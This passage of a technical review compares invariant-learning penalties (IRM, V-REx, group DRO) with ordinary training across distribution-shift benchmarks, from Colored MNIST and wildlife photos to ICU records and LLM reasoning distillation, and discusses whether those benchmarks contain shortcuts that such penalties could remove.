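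Krueger and colleagues ran V-REx on the four DomainBed datasets that take the least compute: Colored MNIST, PACS, VLCS (photographs from four collections) and Office-Home (pictures of everyday objects in four styles). They chose settings using validation data from the training environments. The table gives test accuracy in percent.

| Method | Colored MNIST | VLCS | PACS | Office-Home | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
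| ERM | 52.0 | 77.4 | 85.7 | 67.5 | 70.7 |
| IRM | 51.8 | 78.1 | 84.4 | 66.6 | 70.2 |
| V-REx | 52.1 | 77.9 | 85.8 | 66.7 | 70.6 |

The three methods are within 1.5 points of one another on every dataset, including Colored MNIST, where V-REx had beaten ERM by more than 50 points in the earlier comparison. The 52% figure is an average over three test environments. When the test environment is one of the two where colour usually matches the label, the training data include the reversed environment, so ERM relies on shape and can reach 75% accuracy. When the test environment is the reversed one, ERM relies on colour and is right about 10% of the time. The average of 75%, 75% and 10% is about 53%, close to the 52% figure.

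V-REx must have failed in a similar way, because its average would have been 73% if it had scored 75% in the other two environments and 68.7% in the reversed one, as it did when tuned on test data. The networks and the search over settings also differed between the two comparisons, but the selection rule is the most likely reason V-REx lost its advantage, since the rule favours models that rely on colour whichever penalty is used.

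Two older experiments in the same paper support the same conclusion. On VLCS, Krueger and his co-authors chose settings by test accuracy, and V-REx beat ERM by 1.7 points (73.3% against 71.6%). They then used the same settings on PACS, where V-REx led by 0.5 points (71.1% against 70.6%). The change of dataset may partly explain the smaller lead.

They also suggest a way to time the penalty without data from the test environment. They tracked the sampling gap, which is the difference between accuracy on the training images and accuracy on new images with the same average link between colour and label. On Colored MNIST, test accuracy was highest when they increased the penalty just as this gap began to grow. If they increased it earlier, the network did not learn useful features, and if they increased it later, the network had already memorised the data. They noticed this pattern in these same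 runs and did not test it on another task.

### Photographs, share prices and hospitals

Training scores are rare in experiments on natural data, but Huh and Baidya give them for two problems: telling birds from people in VLCS, and telling opossums from raccoons in Terra Incognita, a set of wildlife photographs that Beery and her co-authors collected.

| Method | VLCS, training | VLCS, test | Gap | Terra Incognita, training | Terra Incognita, test | Gap |
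|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 96% | 75% | 21 | 81% | 39% | 42 |
| IRMv1 | 95% | 74% | 21 | 78% | 38% | 40 |

On Terra Incognita, IRMv1 reduced the gap by two points, but only because training accuracy fell by three points and test accuracy by one. Both methods were less accurate than random guessing at new locations. They may have learned a cue that reversed there, or the proportions of the two species may have changed. Huh and Baidya attribute the lack of improvement to too little overlap between the environments.

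On Terra Incognita, IRMv1 had a lower test risk than ERM (1.30 compared with 1.52) and a slightly higher training risk, so its risk gap was 0.26 smaller. This is weak evidence because the standard deviation of IRMv1's test risk was 0.21. On VLCS, IRMv1 had a higher test risk and a larger risk gap than ERM.

Krueger and his co-authors also used 37 financial indicators to try to predict whether a company's value would rise or fall the following year. They treated each year from 2014 to 2018 as an environment and formed 20 tasks, each with three years for training, one for validation and one for testing. Average test accuracy was 54.6% for ERM, 55.3% for IRM and 55.5% for V-REx, with standard deviations of about five points. The differences were not significant. IRM and V-REx made nearly identical predictions, although both differed from ERM on individual tasks.

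Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, who introduced the WILDS benchmark in 2020, also found no consistent improvement over ERM from IRM or group DRO. Eastwood and colleagues later found an improvement on images from new wildlife cameras, but with quantile risk minimisation.

*From Single-Hospital to Multi-Centre Applications* (Rockenschaub, Hilbert and colleagues, 2023) is the most informative test of V-REx on natural data. It used records of 311,400 intensive care stays from one Dutch, one Swiss and two American sources. The models predicted death, acute kidney injury and sepsis. Each model was trained on three sources and tested on the fourth. The table gives AUC on the fourth source, with ERM first and V-REx second.

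| Task | Dutch data | Swiss data | US data (eICU) | US data (MIMIC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 0.819 / 0.822 | 0.791 / 0.791 | 0.827 / 0.818 | 0.833 / 0.824 |
| Kidney injury | 0.856 / 0.802 | 0.683 / 0.754 | 0.804 / 0.656 | 0.835 / 0.746 |
| Sepsis | 0.742 / 0.674 | 0.746 / 0.688 | 0.711 / 0.672 | 0.787 / 0.728 |

V-REx had a lower AUC than ERM in nine of the twelve comparisons, the same in one and a higher one in two. Its AUC was 0.038 lower on average. The largest shortfall was 0.148, for kidney injury in one of the American sources.

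The one large gain, for kidney injury in the Swiss data, came where ERM had its lowest score of the twelve. A model trained on the Swiss data had an AUC of about 0.826. ERM fell short of this by 0.143, and V-REx recovered about half of the shortfall. We would expect this if the other three sources contained a misleading cue that V-REx removed, but the study doesn't identify one. A user also could not have known in advance that V-REx would help with this source and harm the predictions for the other three.

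Differences in how common each outcome was may explain some of the losses. If one hospital has more deaths, its risk is usually higher even under the best model, and V-REx penalises this difference. But V-REx did the least harm on the death task, even though the death rate ranged from 5.5% to 15.8% between sources, so something else must have contributed to the losses.

Group DRO was safer, and Rockenschaub and colleagues found it significantly better than ERM in two of twelve comparisons and never significantly worse. None of the five special methods they tried was consistently better than ERM. Adding data sources helped more reliably. A model trained with ERM on three sources usually did about as well on the fourth as the best model trained on any one of them, so the user doesn't have to know which single source would have been best.

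### Recent applications

Researchers still use both penalties, and several studies from 2026 report improvements. In most of them, something besides the penalty changed as well.

*RMBRec* (Cai, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) adds a V-REx penalty to a system that recommends products. It treats each type of customer behaviour, such as viewing an item, adding it to a cart or buying it, as an environment. The table gives the share of customers whose next purchase was among the system's top ten recommendations.

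| Shopping site | No penalty | IRMv1 | V-REx |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taobao | 13.2% | 14.6% | 14.6% |
| TMall | 13.6% | 14.1% | 15.5% |
| Beibei | 8.7% | 9.1% | 9.2% |

V-REx improved this share by 6% to 14% in relative terms. The result does not measure a shift gap, because the system is tested on purchases, which are one of the training environments. The main loss covers only purchases, and the losses for views and carts enter the objective only through the penalty, so removing the penalty removes them too. The gain could therefore come from training on views and carts rather than from making the losses equal.

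On TMall, the choice of environments mattered more than the penalty. Only 0.12% of purchases had a matching cart record. When Cai and colleagues left out the cart data, the share rose from 15.5% to 19.0%, a larger gain than V-REx had produced.

IRM has also reduced errors in predicting drilling vibration. A drill bit can stick and then spin violently, which damages equipment. Sensors near the bit are expensive, so Yahia, Figliuzzi and colleagues (2026), in *Domain Generalization for Time Series*, predicted the severity of this vibration from measurements at the surface. They trained on six wells and tested on three wells in other fields. Averaged over five runs, IRM's error was 11.8%, 7.0% and 6.5% lower than the ordinary network's in the three test wells. IRM's average reduction was 8.4%, compared with 10.9% for a rival method that trains the network to remove information about which well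 its data came from. Yahia and her co-authors report that domain generalisation raised the detection rate for severe vibration from 20% to 60%.

The test wells are new environments, so this is better evidence about shift than the shopping data. But the ordinary network had a single output layer where the IRM network had several fully connected layers, so the penalty may not explain all of the improvement. A little data from the new well helped at least as much as IRM did. When Yahia and colleagues retrained part of the ordinary network on the first 10% of each test well, its error fell by 19.1%, 30.2% and 6.5%.

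A larger comparison found much smaller differences. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *EmoPhone*, collected phone and wristband data from university students in three successive years, and about 53,000 reports of how they felt. The models predicted whether a student's stress, arousal, mood or sense of disturbance was high or low. They were trained on data from one or two years and tested on another. Each participant counted as an environment, so there were between 92 and 205 training environments, far more than in the usual image benchmarks.

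Every domain-generalisation method used the same network and the same 30 tuning trials as the plain neural baseline. In the test on a new year, these methods raised AUC by at most 0.007 over the plain network and did not beat standard tree-based methods. IRM had the highest average AUC for arousal, 0.564, compared with 0.552 for the best ordinary model. This difference probably overstates IRM's advantage, because IRM was picked from several methods by its test score. Both scores are close to 0.5, which is chance, so the data may contain too little signal for any penalty to make much difference.

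### Fine-tuning a language model

Cheng, Dai and Sun (2026), in *Invariant Gradient Alignment for Robust Reasoning Distillation*, tested IRM and V-REx by training Llama 2, a pretrained language model with 7 billion parameters, to imitate the written reasoning of GPT-4.5, a stronger model. They created environments by having GPT-4.5 rewrite each problem as a question in mathematics, medicine, law and science while keeping its logical structure. The table gives average accuracy over four reasoning benchmarks, with gaps calculated before rounding.

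| Method | Familiar distribution | Shifted distribution | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 73.1% | 63.8% | 9.4 |
| IRM | 74.9% | 66.7% | 8.1 |
| V-REx | 75.4% | 67.3% | 8.1 |
| The paper's own method | 81.0% | 77.0% | 4.0 |

Both columns come from test problems, so the difference between them estimates the shift gap alone. (The paper lists ERM's average gap as 9.83, which does not match the accuracies it reports.) V-REx narrowed the gap by 1.3 points and raised accuracy on both familiar and shifted problems. Its gain on familiar problems was about two thirds as large as its gain on shifted ones, so most of the gain on shifted problems was a general improvement.

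The extra domains may explain this improvement better than the penalty. ERM scored within one point of a version of the paper's method that trained on a single domain. Another version trained on all four domains by averaging their gradients, which amounts to ERM on the larger dataset. It beat V-REx by 5.3 to 5.5 points on shifted problems in the three benchmarks where it was tested. V-REx's penalty hurt performance if V-REx trained on the same four domains, but the comparison does not isolate the penalty's effect if the training data differed.

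The paper's own method reduces updates to parameters on which the domains conflict. It beat plain averaging over the same four domains by about four points, so comparing domains helped. Cheng and colleagues also found that accuracy on "shifted" problems rose by about ten points when different versions of one problem could appear in both training and test sets, because the model had already seen their logical structure.

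### Do the benchmarks contain a harmful shortcut?

The poor results on natural data could mean that the penalties fail to remove harmful shortcuts, or that the datasets contain no shortcut whose removal would help. A pattern called *accuracy on the line* supports the second explanation. When researchers plot the accuracy of many models on familiar data against their accuracy on shifted data, the points often lie close to a rising line. When this happens, the model with the best accuracy on familiar data also does best under shift, and ERM is a sensible way to find it.

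Colored MNIST has the opposite pattern. If a model follows colour in a fraction $t$ of the images where colour and shape conflict, then

$$\text{training accuracy}=0.75+0.10\,t,\qquad \text{test accuracy}=0.75-0.65\,t .$$

Each point of training accuracy gained from colour lowers test accuracy by 6.5 points. ERM maximises training accuracy, so it finds the model on this line with the lowest test accuracy.

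Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that a benchmark is unsuitable for testing whether a method removes spurious features if in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy have a strong positive correlation across models. They give conditions under which a shift does test this, and show that such a shift should not produce that correlation. Most of the popular benchmarks have it. On this view, the tie between V-REx and ERM in DomainBed is little evidence for or against V-REx.

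The language-model results fit this account. On all four benchmarks, the nine methods used to train the Llama model rank in the same order by accuracy on familiar problems as on shifted problems. None of them improved accuracy on shifted problems while reducing it on familiar ones, as V-REx does on Colored MNIST.

But the points can form a rising line even when every model relies on a harmful shortcut. Suppose that every model answers from colour on a random half of the Colored MNIST images and from shape on the other half, and that the models differ only in how well they read shapes. If their accuracy on shape ranges from 60% to 75%, their training accuracy ranges from 72.5% to 80% and their test accuracy from 35% to 42.5%. The points form a perfect rising line, yet every model would gain at least 25 points at test by ignoring colour. The line is informative only if the models differ in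 how much they rely on the shortcut, and networks that were all trained with ERM may not.

The gap can be large even when models' performance at new locations rises in a straight line with their performance at known ones. For example, every model could make twice as many errors at new locations as at known ones. The gap could come from unfamiliar lighting or camera angles, in which case a penalty on spurious features would not remove it.

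The dispute matters less to someone choosing a method. If most natural shifts resemble the benchmarks, ERM is usually the better choice, whether or not the benchmarks test IRM and V-REx fairly. The exceptions are cases like SpuriVerse, where misleading cues pushed vision-language models below random guessing. A user who suspects such a cue can collect a small test set in which the cue is absent or reversed, such as photos of cows on sand. This set would show whether the model relies on the cue and provide the kind of validation data that both penalties need on Colored MNIST.
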